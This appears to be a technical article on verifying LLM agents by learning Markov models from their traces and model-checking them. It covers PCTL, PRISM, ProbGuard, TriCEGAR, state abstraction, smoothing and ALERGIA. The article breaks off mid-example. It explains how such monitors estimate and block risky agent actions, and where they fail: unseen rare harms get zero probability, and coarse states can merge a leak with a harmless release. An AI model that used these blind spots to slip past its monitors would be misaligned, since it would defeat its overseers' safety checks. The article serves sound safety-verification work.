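# Probabilistic model checking of AI agents with models learned from their behavior

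## Markov models, temporal logic and what a model checker computes

Probabilistic model checking is a method of formal verification for systems that behave partly at random. An engineer models the system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and writes the requirement as a logical formula. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the model satisfies the formula. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, when the main aim was to show that randomized algorithms are correct, and describes its later use in wireless protocols, airbags, pacemakers and mobile robots.

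In most of that work, the engineer knows how the system operates and writes the model from its design. Nobody has such a design for an AI agent built on a large language model. Some researchers therefore record the agent's runs, fit a Markov model to the records and give the fitted model to the model checker. They use the computed probability to assess the agent, to warn of trouble during a run, or to block an action that looks too risky. Each use requires inferring something about the agent from a proof about the fitted model. Classical verification does not need this inference because it takes a correct model as given. The main question about the method is how far the inference is justified, and answering it requires knowing what the model checker does when the model is correct.

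### An agent as a random process

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM agent as a system in which a large language model selects and orders tool calls, sub-tasks or robotic actions. In practice, the agent runs in a loop. The language model outputs a tool call, such as a command to run or a file to change. The tool runs and returns an observation, such as an error message or the contents of a web page. The surrounding software adds the observation to the language model's input, and the loop repeats until the agent stops. A *trace* is the recorded sequence of situations and actions in one run.

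Two runs from the same instruction seldom produce the same trace. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws from those probabilities at random. The environment also varies, as when a flaky test fails, a page changes or a user gives an unexpected answer. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring system for LLM agents, therefore treats the agent and its environment as one random transition system. In this system, an implicit rule, which no one wrote down, picks each action with probabilities that depend on the interaction so far.

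Some of the randomness also comes from the observer's limited view. An analyst who knows only that "the agent is editing code" will see different things happen next on different occasions, even where the full text of the agent's context would have determined what happened next.

### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A *discrete-time Markov chain* (DTMC) consists of a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a fixed probability P(s, s′) of moving from each state s to each state s′ in one step. The probabilities out of any state add up to one. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

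A model of a coding agent might have four states. In Edit, the agent changes the code, and in Test, it runs the test suite. In Done, it has finished the task, and in Harm, it has done something forbidden, such as deleting a directory outside its project.

| From | to Edit | to Test | to Done | to Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Test | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Done | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
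| Harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Done and Harm are *absorbing* states, meaning the chain never leaves them once it enters. Done is absorbing because a run that has ended still needs a next state. Making Harm absorbing is a deliberate simplification. A real agent may keep working after it deletes the wrong directory, but its later actions don't matter if the only question is whether harm ever occurs.

Using the fixed table assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. In this chain, the agent returns to Edit after a test with probability 0.5, whether it is the first test or the tenth. This is a strong assumption about an agent whose input contains the whole conversation so far. When the property fails, a modeler can sometimes restore it by including the relevant history in the state, for example by splitting Edit into "editing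 for the first time" and "editing after a failed test", though this adds states to the model.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds choice. In each state one or more actions are available, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. Suppose that in Edit the agent could work either on the live project or on a copy, with a smaller chance of harm on the copy. Edit would then have two rows in the table, and the model would not specify which one applies. A *policy* is a rule that selects the action in each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) allows a policy to depend on the whole path up to the present, and calls it *memoryless* if it depends only on the current state. Fixing a memoryless policy removes the choice and turns the MDP into a DTMC. A DTMC is itself an MDP with one choice per state.

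For agents, the choice between a DTMC and an MDP depends mostly on what the analyst wants to know. A deployed agent already has a policy, encoded in its language model, so a DTMC describes the agent and its surroundings running together. The analyst needs an MDP when actions must stay separate from their outcomes, for instance to calculate how bad the outcomes could be under another policy, or to block an action before the agent takes it.

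### The probability of ever reaching harm

The *reachability probability* of a set of states is the probability that a run from a given state ever enters that set. In the coding example, the quantity of interest is the probability of ever reaching Harm from Edit. The agent can repeat the loop of Edit and Test any number of times, so there are infinitely many paths, and their probabilities can't be added one by one. The reachability probability can be found by solving equations instead.

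Write x for the probability of ever reaching Harm from Edit, and y for the same probability from Test. From Edit the agent goes straight to Harm with probability 0.02, and otherwise finds itself in Test, where the remaining risk is y by definition:

x = 0.02 + 0.98 · y

From Test it finishes with probability 0.5, after which the risk is zero, or returns to Edit with probability 0.5, where the risk is x again:

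y = 0.5 · x

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = 0.02 + 0.98 · 0.5 · x, so 0.51 · x = 0.02 and x is about 0.039. The agent has about a 3.9% probability of ever reaching Harm from Edit, and half of that, just under 2%, from Test.

The infinite sum gives the same result. A full trip from Edit through Test and back has probability 0.98 · 0.5 = 0.49, so the total is 0.02 · (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …), or about 0.039. The sum in brackets is the average number of edits in a run, about 1.96, so the risk over a whole run is almost twice the 2% risk of a single edit. If a test sent the agent back to Edit nine times out of ten, with everything else unchanged, the answer would rise to 17%, even though the risk of each edit would still be 2%. Agents' runs can be long, and the way small risks per step add up depends on the loops. The equations take account of every loop at once, which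 is a large part of the method's appeal for agents.

The state Done also has an equation, but the table gives it as d = d, which every number satisfies. The modeler has to notice that Harm is unreachable from Done and set d to zero. Once all such states are set to zero, the system of equations has exactly one solution, and the size of the system grows only in proportion to the number of states, as *Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Model Checking* (2020) notes.

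### Stating requirements in PCTL

Requirements must be written in a precise notation for a model checker to check them, whether they are as simple as "never reach Harm" or involve deadlines or an order of events. The usual notation for Markov chains is *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL). Hansson and Jonsson introduced it in *A logic for reasoning about time and reliability* (1994) for requirements such as "after a request, there is at least a 98% probability of service within two seconds". They also gave algorithms that check a formula against a chain in a number of arithmetic operations polynomial in the sizes of the formula and the chain.

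PCTL has two layers. Formulas about a state are true or false there: "this state is Harm" is one, and so is any combination of such statements with *and*, *or* and *not*. Formulas about a path concern a whole future, and four temporal operators build them. PRISM's *The P operator*, a page in the manual of the model checker PRISM, defines them as follows:

- X a ("next"): a is true in the second state of the path, one step from now.
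- a U b ("until"): b becomes true at some point, and a is true in every state before that.
- F a ("eventually"): a becomes true at some point. This is "until" with nothing required beforehand.
- G a ("always"): a is true in every state of the path.

"Until", "eventually" and "always" can also take a *step bound*. For example, F<=3 a requires a to become true within three transitions. The P operator joins the two layers by turning a statement about futures into a statement about a state. P<0.05 [ F harm ] is true in a state if the probability of ever reaching Harm from there is below 5%. In the example, it is true in Edit, but P<0.01 [ F harm ] is false there.

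Often the number is more useful than the verdict. The query P=? [ F harm ] returns the probability itself. For the coding agent, starting in Edit, such queries give:

| Query | In words | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P=? [ X harm ] | the next step is harmful | 0.02 |
| P=? [ F<=3 harm ] | harm within three steps | 0.0298 |
| P=? [ F harm ] | harm at any time | 0.0392 |
| P=? [ G !harm ] | no harm, ever | 0.9608 |
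| P=? [ !harm U done ] | the task gets done without harm | 0.9608 |
| P=? [ !harm U<=2 done ] | the same, within two steps | 0.49 |

(The exclamation mark means "not".) The two values of 0.9608 agree only because this agent is certain to stop eventually. "Always not harm" is also true of a harmless run that never finishes, whereas "until done" requires the run to reach Done. If an agent can get stuck, the two values differ, and someone who checks only safety will count the harmless stuck runs as successes.

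In an MDP, the probability depends on the policy, so the query must specify either the lowest probability over all policies, written Pmin=?, or the highest, written Pmax=?.

### How PCTL differs from CTL and LTL

PCTL is based on *computation tree logic* (CTL), an older logic without probabilities. Instead of P with a bound, CTL has A, "on all paths", and E, "on some path". The CTL requirement A [ G !harm ] holds only if no possible path reaches Harm. The coding agent fails this requirement. According to PRISM's *Non-probabilistic Properties* page, when a requirement of this form fails, the tool produces a counterexample, a path that reaches the forbidden state. Here that path is a single step from Edit to Harm.

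The verdict would be the same if the probability of harm were one in a billion. An agent that draws its text at random has some tiny probability of producing each of many bad outputs, so a CTL requirement to avoid them "on all paths" fails for good and bad agents alike. CTL can also be too strict about what must eventually happen. In CTL, it is false that the coding agent always ends up in Done or Harm, because it could alternate between Edit and Test forever. The probability of doing so is zero, however, and the PCTL statement P>=1 [ F (done | harm) ] is true.

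Wang and colleagues use both logics. They write the safety requirement in CTL as "on all paths, always not unsafe". This formula is either true or false in a given state, so it has no probability. They then drop "on all paths" and compute the probability of the remaining path formula with the query P=? [ G !unsafe ]. The user still specifies what counts as unsafe in yes-or-no terms, and only the query involves a probability.

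A formula in *linear temporal logic* (LTL) describes a single path, and its temporal operators can nest freely, whereas in PCTL each temporal operator must sit directly inside a P. This difference changes the answers. "At some point a test sends the agent back to Edit" is the LTL formula F (test & X edit), and its probability from Edit is 0.98 · 0.5 = 0.49. The nearest PCTL formula, F (test & P>=0.5 [ X edit ]), needs a second P around the "next". It describes reaching a test that is at least 50% likely to send the agent back, whether or not it then does, and its probability is 0.98. Both PRISM and Storm, another widely used model checker, accept LTL formulas inside the P operator, so a user can choose whichever logic fits the requirement.

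### What PRISM and Storm do with the equations

PRISM and Storm are open-source probabilistic model checkers. The University of Oxford leads PRISM's development. Storm is about a decade old, and its developers built it to be fast and easy to extend. Both programs take a model and a property as input. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes three possible outcomes, somewhat simplified: the property holds, it does not hold, or the program runs out of time or memory.

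The user can write the model in a small language. In PRISM the first row of the coding agent's table becomes a single command, with the states numbered from 0 for Edit to 3 for Harm:

`[] s=0 -> 0.98:(s'=1) + 0.02:(s'=3);`

The program uses these commands to generate every state a run can reach and the full table of transitions. Volk and colleagues demonstrate this in Storm with a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A few pages of code produce a model with around 22,500 states. A tool can also read the states and probabilities directly from a list, which is the natural choice for a model estimated from traces.

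Next the program simplifies the model and solves the equations. With two unknowns this takes a line of algebra, but for large systems PRISM uses iterative methods. The simplest sets every unknown to zero, then repeatedly substitutes the current values into the right-hand sides of the equations. For Edit this produces 0.02, 0.02, 0.0298, 0.0298, 0.0346 and so on towards 0.0392. The value after k rounds is the probability of harm within k steps. For an MDP, each round also selects the best or worst action in every state, and the procedure is called value iteration.

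According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, the program by default stops iterating when no value changes by more than one part in a million, relative to its size, between rounds. It reports an error if this hasn't happened after 10,000 rounds. Small changes do not guarantee that the answer is close. Suppose a state leads to Harm with probability one in ten million, to Done with the same probability, and otherwise back to itself. The true probability of harm is one half, but the first round of value iteration raises the estimate from zero to only one in ten million. If the user had told PRISM to stop when *absolute* changes fell below one in a million, it would return that estimate. With the default relative test, it would instead report an error after 10,000 rounds. PRISM also has a safer method, interval iteration, which computes one sequence of estimates that rises from below the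 true value and another that falls from above it. For the coding agent, starting from zero and one, twenty rounds show that the answer is between 0.0392 and 0.0400.

The models can be very large. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of Bluetooth that covered chains of more than ten billion states. This is possible because a protocol is regular enough to be stored in compressed form. Solving the equations is therefore seldom the weak point when the model describes an agent.

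### Soundness

A verification method is *sound* if whatever it certifies as safe is safe in the real system. For a model checker to be sound, it must compute correctly on the model, and the model must match the system. Markov chain theory and careful numerical methods ensure that the computation is correct, but not that the model matches the system. *Quest for correctness*, a set of lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, gives the standard warning that such verification is "only as good as the model of the system".

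A *specified model* is written down from the system's design, so it can be checked against that design. In the board game, the die has six faces, so each outcome gets probability one sixth. Volk and colleagues leave the number of players out of the state. They can justify this from the rules, because the players cooperate and their number does not matter. The rules also do not change over time. In real engineering, a specification can omit a failure that later occurs. But if the specified model captures the system's behavior, the computed probability is the system's probability, and soundness follows.

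Some systems are only partly understood. In biology, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, modelers often treat the Markov model as a hypothesis and compare its predictions with laboratory experiments. Researchers have also learned Markov models from data, including models of how thousands of people used an app, inferred from logs, and of how participants interact in US Supreme Court cases, built from transcripts. Those studies looked for patterns, so an error in the model would have meant missing an insight. An error is much more serious when someone relies on a model checker's result to let an agent act unsupervised.

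For a *learned model*, whose transitions and often whose states come from an agent's traces, each of the board game's assurances is missing. Dantas and colleagues count verification on inaccurate formal models among the weak points of current work on LLM agents, and with a learned model the inaccuracy can enter in three places:

- **States.** Edit covers both the correction of a comment and the rewriting of a deployment script, and no rulebook shows that the difference is irrelevant to harm.
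- **Transitions.** The 0.02 is an estimate from a limited number of runs. If the true figure is 0.021, the probability of ever reaching Harm is 4.1%, and a certificate of "below 4%" is false.
- **Changes in the agent.** A developer may replace the language model, rewrite its instructions or give it a new tool, and the old traces then describe an agent that is no longer running.

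## Turning an agent's recorded runs into a finite set of states

The four states of the coding agent came from a table that someone wrote by hand. With a real agent, the analyst starts from logs and must decide which recorded situations count as the same. A *state abstraction* is a rule that maps each detailed situation to one of finitely many states. All the transition counts depend on this rule, so a poor one spoils the model no matter how many runs the analyst records.

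### What the log holds

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds states automatically from an agent's log. The software intercepts each tool call and stores the tool's name, arguments and returned observation, along with a snapshot of some internal variables. Some variables describe the task and stay fixed during a run, such as the number of the issue the agent has to resolve. Others are flags that mark progress, such as whether the tests have passed. The rest are running statistics and by-products, such as the step count, the number of errors and the size of the code changes. The developer chooses which variables to store, and a model built from the log cannot make distinctions that depend on variables that were not logged.

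Raw situations are useless for counting because they hardly ever repeat. The agent's input grows at every step, so no situation recorded in full detail occurs twice even within one run. Heavy simplification does not solve the problem. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) assigned one of 24 activities, such as a search or an edit, to each step in 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, a program that resolves issues in software repositories. The runs still followed 1,730 different sequences of activities, and 82% of the runs had a sequence that no other run shared. Sequences repeat more on short tasks. The 8,337 runs on web-browsing tasks, with a median of five steps, followed only 827 different sequences.

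Too many states can make a model worse at predicting an agent's next activity. Cho and colleagues also applied RPNI, an older algorithm that infers automata from examples. On the SWE-agent traces, it had 59,510 states when it reached its two-minute limit on computing time. They measured how well the current state predicts the next activity, in bits of surprise per step, where lower is better. Over five datasets, RPNI averaged 3.40 bits, while ignoring the state and using only the overall frequency of each activity gave 2.44 bits. RPNI did worse because most of its states had too few visits to give reliable frequencies. Machines with 8 to 25 states averaged 0.93 bits.

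### When a finite model exists

An agent whose memory can grow without limit has infinitely many possible states. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) works out which agent designs have a finite model. It separates the language model, which selects actions, from the software around it, and classifies that software by the memory it keeps between steps.

| Memory kept between steps | Resulting model | What an analyst can compute |
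|---|---|---|
| Bounded | A finite Markov chain, or an MDP if the environment's behavior is partly left open | Reachability probabilities, with ordinary model checkers |
| A stack of subtasks, each returning to the task that called it | A probabilistic pushdown model, which is a finite model plus the stack | Reachability, with methods for recursive systems |
| An unlimited store that the agent can read and write anywhere | No finite model in general | No algorithm settles reachability in every case |

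The same software framework can belong in different rows depending on its configuration. A ReAct agent, which alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, can have a finite model if it rereads only a fixed window of its history. It does not have one if it can keep adding notes to files and reread them freely, as Auto-GPT-style agents do. A developer can make such an agent finite again by limiting its steps or storage.

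A finite model can still be too large to use. A language model that reads 100,000 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500,000 possible inputs. The theorem for bounded memory assumes that the state includes everything that can influence later decisions, which for a language model means all the text it can still read. States like Edit and Test are much coarser, so the theorem does not show that they are good enough. The theorem also requires that all situations grouped into one state allow the same moves. For the probabilities of a Markov chain to be correct, the agent must also make each move with the same probability in all of those situations.

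### States declared by the developer

In the most direct approach, the developer writes the rules that map log entries to states. AgentGuard, the predecessor of TriCEGAR, uses such rules and learns an MDP from the agent's inputs and outputs. For the coding agent, one rule might assign the state Test to every step whose command begins with "pytest". The resulting states have names that people understand, and a safety requirement can refer to them directly.

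Koohestani and colleagues built TriCEGAR because hand-written rules take a lot of work and break when the agent changes, such as when a tool gets a new interface. If the coding agent switched to running its tests with "make check", it would no longer enter the Test state, and the model would be wrong without any error message. Such rules also separate only the situations the developer thought to separate, which is a weakness when the purpose is to find unexpected dangers.

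### Predicates taken from the safety rule

ProbGuard builds its states by *predicate abstraction*. A *predicate* is a condition that is either true or false in each situation. The analyst picks a list of predicates, evaluates all of them in every recorded situation, and uses the resulting list of true and false values as the state. Wang and colleagues take the predicates from the safety rule that the agent must obey.

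Their example is a household robot that is cooking dinner. It puts water on the stove and then receives a second request, to fetch a package from the front porch. The rule forbids it to be out of the kitchen for ten minutes or more while the stove is on. This rule contains three predicates, and a run that goes wrong passes through four states:

| Stove on | Robot in kitchen | Away ten minutes or more | Situation |
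|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | false | The robot has not started cooking |
| true | true | false | The water heats while the robot is present |
| true | false | false | The robot is fetching the package |
| true | false | true | The robot has broken the rule |

Three predicates give eight combinations. If the clock counts only time spent outside the kitchen, the robot can't be in the kitchen with the ten minutes used up, which rules out two combinations and leaves six. In ProbGuard, a domain expert specifies which combinations are impossible and which transitions can't happen, such as a car arriving at its destination after a collision. All this took only about 200 lines of Python for household robots and 250 for self-driving cars. But the number of combinations doubles with each predicate, so ten predicates allow up to 1,024 states.

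The main strength of this approach is that a safe situation never shares a state with an unsafe one, because the predicates that define "unsafe" are part of the state. However, predicting a harm may require other predicates. For example, the third row of the table covers both a robot that left the kitchen one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago, so the model gives them the same probability of breaking the rule. The developer could separate them by adding a predicate such as "away five minutes or more", or a counter. Wang and colleagues use a counter for traffic rules with deadlines, but a counter for a 100-step deadline can multiply the number of states by 103. They warn that too coarse an abstraction biases the estimated risk and that their error bounds do not account for this bias.

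The approach also needs predicates that a program can evaluate. A simulator can report whether the stove is on, but a program that has to determine from the text whether an email reveals confidential information will sometimes put a situation in the wrong state.

### A tree of conditions learned from the log

TriCEGAR finds its predicates by searching the log. The candidates are simple conditions on the logged variables: a number exceeds a threshold, a flag is true, or a collection is empty or has more than a set number of items. Conditions on the meaning of text are still in development. TriCEGAR arranges the chosen predicates in a decision tree. Each situation starts at the root and follows the true or false branch at every predicate until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf is a state.

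To choose a predicate, the program measures how much it helps to predict the agent's next tool call. Let B be the set of situations that reach some point in the tree, π a candidate predicate, B_true and B_false the two parts into which π divides B, and A the next tool call. The *information gain* of π is

IG(B, π) = H(A | B) − (|B_true| / |B|) · H(A | B_true) − (|B_false| / |B|) · H(A | B_false)

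Here |B| is the number of situations in B, and H is the entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is the share of situations in which a given tool comes next. Entropy is zero if the next tool is always the same and one bit if each of two tools comes next half the time.

Suppose the coding agent calls "edit" in 50 of 100 situations and "commit" in the other 50, so the entropy is 1 bit. The flag "tests passed" is true in 50 situations, 45 of which lead to a commit, and false in the other 50, 45 of which lead to an edit. Each half has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so splitting on the flag gains 0.53 bits. A predicate unrelated to the choice, such as whether the issue number is even, would gain about zero. The program splits on the predicate with the highest gain and repeats this in each part until no predicate gains more than a set minimum.

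The next tool call is a convenient prediction target because it is in every log and nobody has to label anything. But TriCEGAR's model is an MDP in which the tools are the actions, so each tool should have the same distribution of outcomes throughout a state, and states chosen to predict the next call may not have this property. For example, an agent might be just as likely to publish its code when the code contains a password as when it doesn't. Splitting a state on the password would then not help predict the next call, so the model would treat a harmless release and a leak as the same action in the same state.

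Rare conditions are a further problem. The gain from a predicate can't exceed the predicate's entropy, so a condition that holds in one situation out of a thousand has a gain of at most about 0.011 bits, even if it completely determines what the agent does next. Koohestani and colleagues set the minimum gain to stop the tree from fitting chance patterns in small logs, but a minimum above 0.011 bits would also exclude every condition this rare, including any that precede serious harm.

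Koohestani and colleagues tested their system on an agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 baseline traces with randomized file operations and 1,000 test traces with injected anomalies: extreme lengths, unbalanced ratios of reads to writes, and malformed file paths. The system raised an alarm when a run was improbable under the learned model. It detected the abnormal lengths and ratios but raised many false alarms about ratios. They give no counts and do not say how well it detected malformed paths. Because the traces came from random operations, the test shows that the software works end to end but gives little evidence of how well such a tree would describe a language model's choices.

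They suspected from the false alarms that some states were too broad. For example, their tree might split on whether the agent has written any files. That split treats one write the same as fifty, so it can't track a ratio.

### Refining states with counterexamples

As a remedy, they propose *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR), from which the system takes its name. The method dates from 2000 and was designed for specified models. It starts with a coarse abstraction and splits states only where the coarseness leads to a wrong answer.

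Suppose a specified model of a software release has separate states for "tests passed" and "tests failed", and only passing code can go on to deployment. To reduce the number of states, an analyst merges the two into "tested". The merged model contains a path on which the tests fail and the code is deployed anyway, and the model checker reports it as a counterexample. The program then tries to follow this path in the original model and finds that it is impossible, so the counterexample is *spurious*. The program splits "tested" in two, which removes the path, and checks the requirement again. If the original model had allowed the path, the violation would have been real.

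In a probabilistic model, a counterexample is usually a set of paths. The coding agent with a 3.9% risk of harm violates the requirement "below 3%", but no single path is probable enough to show this. The direct step from Edit to Harm has probability 0.02. The path that goes through one test first has probability 0.0098, which brings the total to 0.0298. Adding the path through two tests, with probability 0.0048, raises the total to 0.0346, which is over the limit. A program can check whether this counterexample is spurious in a specified MDP by calculating how probable such paths are in the detailed model.

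An agent has no detailed model to check a counterexample against, only the log of its runs. In TriCEGAR's design, the program looks up the counterexample in a tree of all the recorded sequences and treats it as spurious if one of its steps has no match. A missing match shows only that nobody has observed the path. The agent may be unable to take it, or may not have taken it yet. An event that happens in one run out of a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 independent runs. Long paths are especially likely to be missing. Most of the SWE-agent runs followed a sequence that no other run followed, so leaving any one of those runs out of the log would have made its sequence count as unobserved.

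Refinement can remove a real danger from the model. Each split divides the recorded transitions among smaller states, and TriCEGAR gives probability zero to any transition that is not in the log. After enough splits, the model allows little besides the recorded runs. If none of those runs ended in harm, the computed risk is close to zero or exactly zero, whatever the agent's true risk. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that if a property holds in their model, it holds for all observed traces, but unobserved behavior may still violate it. They left the refinement loop to future work, so their experiment can't show whether refinement would reduce the false alarms.

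An earlier paper, *Verifying Complex Systems Probabilistically through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) by Jingyi Wang, Jun Sun and Shengchao Qin, dealt with the same difficulty statistically. Their method also learns a probabilistic model from traces and refines the abstraction. It ends with either a counterexample and a bound on the probability that the counterexample is spurious, or a model in which the property holds. They call that model a proof obligation, meaning that the property is verified only if the model is correct. They tried the method on several benchmark systems and a real water purification system.

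### Clustering similar steps

A decision tree needs variables that a developer has named in advance, but much of an agent's log is free text, which clustering can use. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that turns each step of a run into a list of numbers and groups steps with similar numbers. The numbers can come from simple rules that record the type of tool, an error code and whether the step is a retry, or from a sentence encoder, a neural network that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.

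TraceToChain groups steps using Ward's method, which starts with each step as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least spread. It chooses how many clusters to keep by comparing the *silhouette score* for each possible number. The score is high when steps lie close to their own cluster and far from the nearest other one. Each cluster becomes a state, and two absorbing states for success and failure complete the chain. In the published examples, the clusters correspond to activities such as planning, calling a tool, retrying and interpreting an error.

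The features in those examples came from rules, and every listed cluster contained steps of only one type, so the clustering returned categories that the rules had already defined. The program's developers also used synthetic traces, which they generated from transition tables based on published summaries of seven agent frameworks. They left raw traces from real coding and customer-service tasks for later. The examples therefore don't show how well the method would work on the messy text of real runs, where it would be most useful.

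Clustering steps by similarity can group together steps with very different consequences. A command that deletes a temporary build folder and one that deletes the user's home folder differ by a few characters, so an encoder may well place them close together. Neither Ward's method nor the silhouette score takes into account what happens after a step. TraceToChain does test afterwards whether a Markov chain fits the resulting sequences, and if the test fails, the analyst is meant to try other features.

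The clusters also depend on the sample of traces. To estimate uncertainty, TraceToChain resamples its traces and recomputes the transition probabilities, normally keeping the original clusters. When it reclusters each new sample, the uncertainty intervals become wider, so the default intervals leave out some of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of states.

### One machine for a whole corpus

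Cho and colleagues use a much simpler rule, in which the state is the agent's most recent activity. They label each message in a trace with the name of the tool it calls or, if it calls none, with an action tag, a command or the message type. They then combine all the traces into a tree in which runs share a branch until their labels differ. Finally, they merge all points in the tree reached by the same activity. In the sequence "user, search, edit, search, execute", the two searches become one state, and the path between them becomes a loop from search to edit and back. This produces a single finite-state machine for the entire collection in a fraction of a second.

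On twelve public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states. These numbers are small because the labeling gives each machine one state per activity plus a starting state, and the datasets had between 6 and 42 activities. The conference abstract of *Automata from Agent Traces* called the machine "provably minimal", but the later full text omits that claim.

The machines describe the order of activities well. On traces that Cho and colleagues held back, the machines allowed at least 99.7% of the steps on average, and they rejected nearly every trace whose steps were randomly shuffled. But the share of steps allowed did not separate failed runs from successful ones any better than chance, because both kinds move through the same states along mostly the same transitions. A machine can therefore reproduce almost all of an agent's behavior and still have states that are useless for judging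 risk.

Two features of the construction make it risky for safety analysis in particular. First, it discards any transition that occurs only once in the whole collection, unless that transition is the only way out of its state. This simplifies the machine, but if one run in 2,000 went from an edit to a destructive command, that transition could be lost. Second, the labels can hide dangerous actions. The SWE-agent traces have a broad category for executing commands, which could include both running a program and wiping a directory.

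However, states of this kind seem to remain usable when the language model changes. One benchmark contains runs of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same customer-service tasks. State machines built from one model's runs allowed between 96% and 99% of the steps in another's, on average. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and tasks shape the set of states and transitions more than the language model does, while the probabilities differ between models. A developer who replaces the language model might therefore be able to keep the states but would have to re-estimate the probabilities.

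Cho and colleagues also compared their method with ProbGuard on five datasets. Nobody had written safety predicates for these traces, so they used the most recent activity as ProbGuard's state. They measured how often each method gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. ProbGuard averaged 64%, and their method averaged 82%. They attribute the gap partly to better states, but both methods had nearly the same states in this test. More likely, their method did better because it also used information about what happened in each state, such as error rates and message length. The comparison doesn't show how ProbGuard would have done with predicates written for these tasks. It also tested prediction of task failure, and an agent can fail a task without breaking any safety rule.

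## Learning transitions and their probabilities

After a state abstraction has turned the traces into sequences of states, the analyst still needs the probability of each transition. The simplest method is to count. If the traces leave state i a total of n_i times, and n_ij of those steps go to state j, the *frequency estimate* is

P̂(i, j) = n_ij / n_i

Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the transition probabilities under which the recorded traces are most likely. These estimates are hard to improve on for common transitions but can be badly wrong for rare ones, and transitions to harm are usually rare.

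Suppose an analyst's traces of the coding agent contain 30 edits. The true probability of harm is 2% per edit, so the probability that none of the 30 led to Harm is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. In that case the learned chain has no transition to Harm, and the model checker computes a risk of exactly zero. The analyst then has a proof of perfect safety for an agent that does harm in 3.9% of runs. If one edit did lead to Harm, the estimate per edit would be 1/30 and the computed risk 6.5%, so 30 edits can't produce a computed risk between zero and 6.5%.

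### Laplace smoothing

The usual remedy is *Laplace smoothing*, which adds a small constant α to the count of every transition that could occur. If k_i states can follow state i, the estimate for each of them is

P̂(i, j) = (n_ij + α) / (n_i + α · k_i)

and all other transitions keep probability zero. Two states can follow Edit. With α = 1 and no harm in 30 edits, the estimate for Harm is 1/32, or 3.1%. If half of the 30 tests sent the agent back to Edit, the estimate for Test stays at one half, and the computed risk per run is about 6.1%.

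That is too high, but at least it isn't zero. The trouble is that the figure comes almost entirely from the constant:

| α | Estimated risk per edit | Computed risk per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 11.1% |

The same 30 harmless edits would give 6.1% even if the true risk per edit were one in a million. The estimate also depends on how many states the analyst uses to describe harm. If Harm were split into five states, such as "deleted a directory" and "leaked a password", each would get its own constant, and the estimated total risk per run would rise to 24% with no change in the data. More data reduces the effect of smoothing. With 60 harms in 3,000 edits, smoothing moves the estimate only from 2% to 2.03%. But if harm follows one edit in 100,000, then 3,000 edits will probably contain no harms, and the smoothed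 estimate will be about 33 times too high.

Smoothing also requires a list of the possible transitions. A domain expert can write one, as ProbGuard's users do when they rule out transitions that can't happen. If the expert leaves out a real route to harm and no trace contains it, the model gives that route probability zero whatever the smoothing constant. Without a list, the program has to smooth every transition. Cho and colleagues do this when they predict an agent's next activity, adding one to the count of every activity after every state. This makes sense for prediction, where a model gets an infinitely bad score if something it ruled out happens. In a risk calculation, it adds false routes to harm. If the analyst smoothed Edit and Test over all four states of the coding agent, the computed risk would be 10.8%, because the model would contain a direct step from Test to Harm that the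 real agent never takes.

### Learning the states by merging

Counting transitions requires the states to be defined in advance, but ALERGIA, an algorithm that Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, infers them from the sequences. It treats two points in the traces as the same state if what happens afterwards is statistically the same. The result can therefore show whether "editing for the first time" and "editing after a failed test" need to be separate states. Someone still has to choose an initial abstraction that gives every step a label, but several states can share a label.

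Suppose the coding agent is more likely to cause harm after its tests fail. Its first edit leads to harm with probability 2%, and each later edit with probability 10%. An analyst records 1,000 runs, and the counts happen to match these probabilities exactly.

**Building the tree.** The program first combines the traces into a *prefix tree*, as Cho and colleagues do, and stores at each node how many runs passed through it. The root is the first Edit, with 1,000 runs, of which 980 go on to Test and 20 to Harm. Then 490 of the 980 return to Edit, at a second Edit node, and from there 441 go on to Test and 49 to Harm.

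**Testing compatibility.** The program now has to decide whether the second Edit is the same state as the first. The labels must match, and for each possible next label the two observed shares must be close. If f₁ of n₁ runs at one node continue with a given label, and f₂ of n₂ at the other, the test is

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ · ln(2/ε))

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to be from the true probability. The parameter ε controls how often the test separates two nodes that are really the same. With ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.104. The shares of harm, 0.02 and 0.10, differ by only 0.08, so the nodes pass. The program repeats the test on each pair of matching successors, down to the ends of the branches, and any failure would keep the nodes separate.

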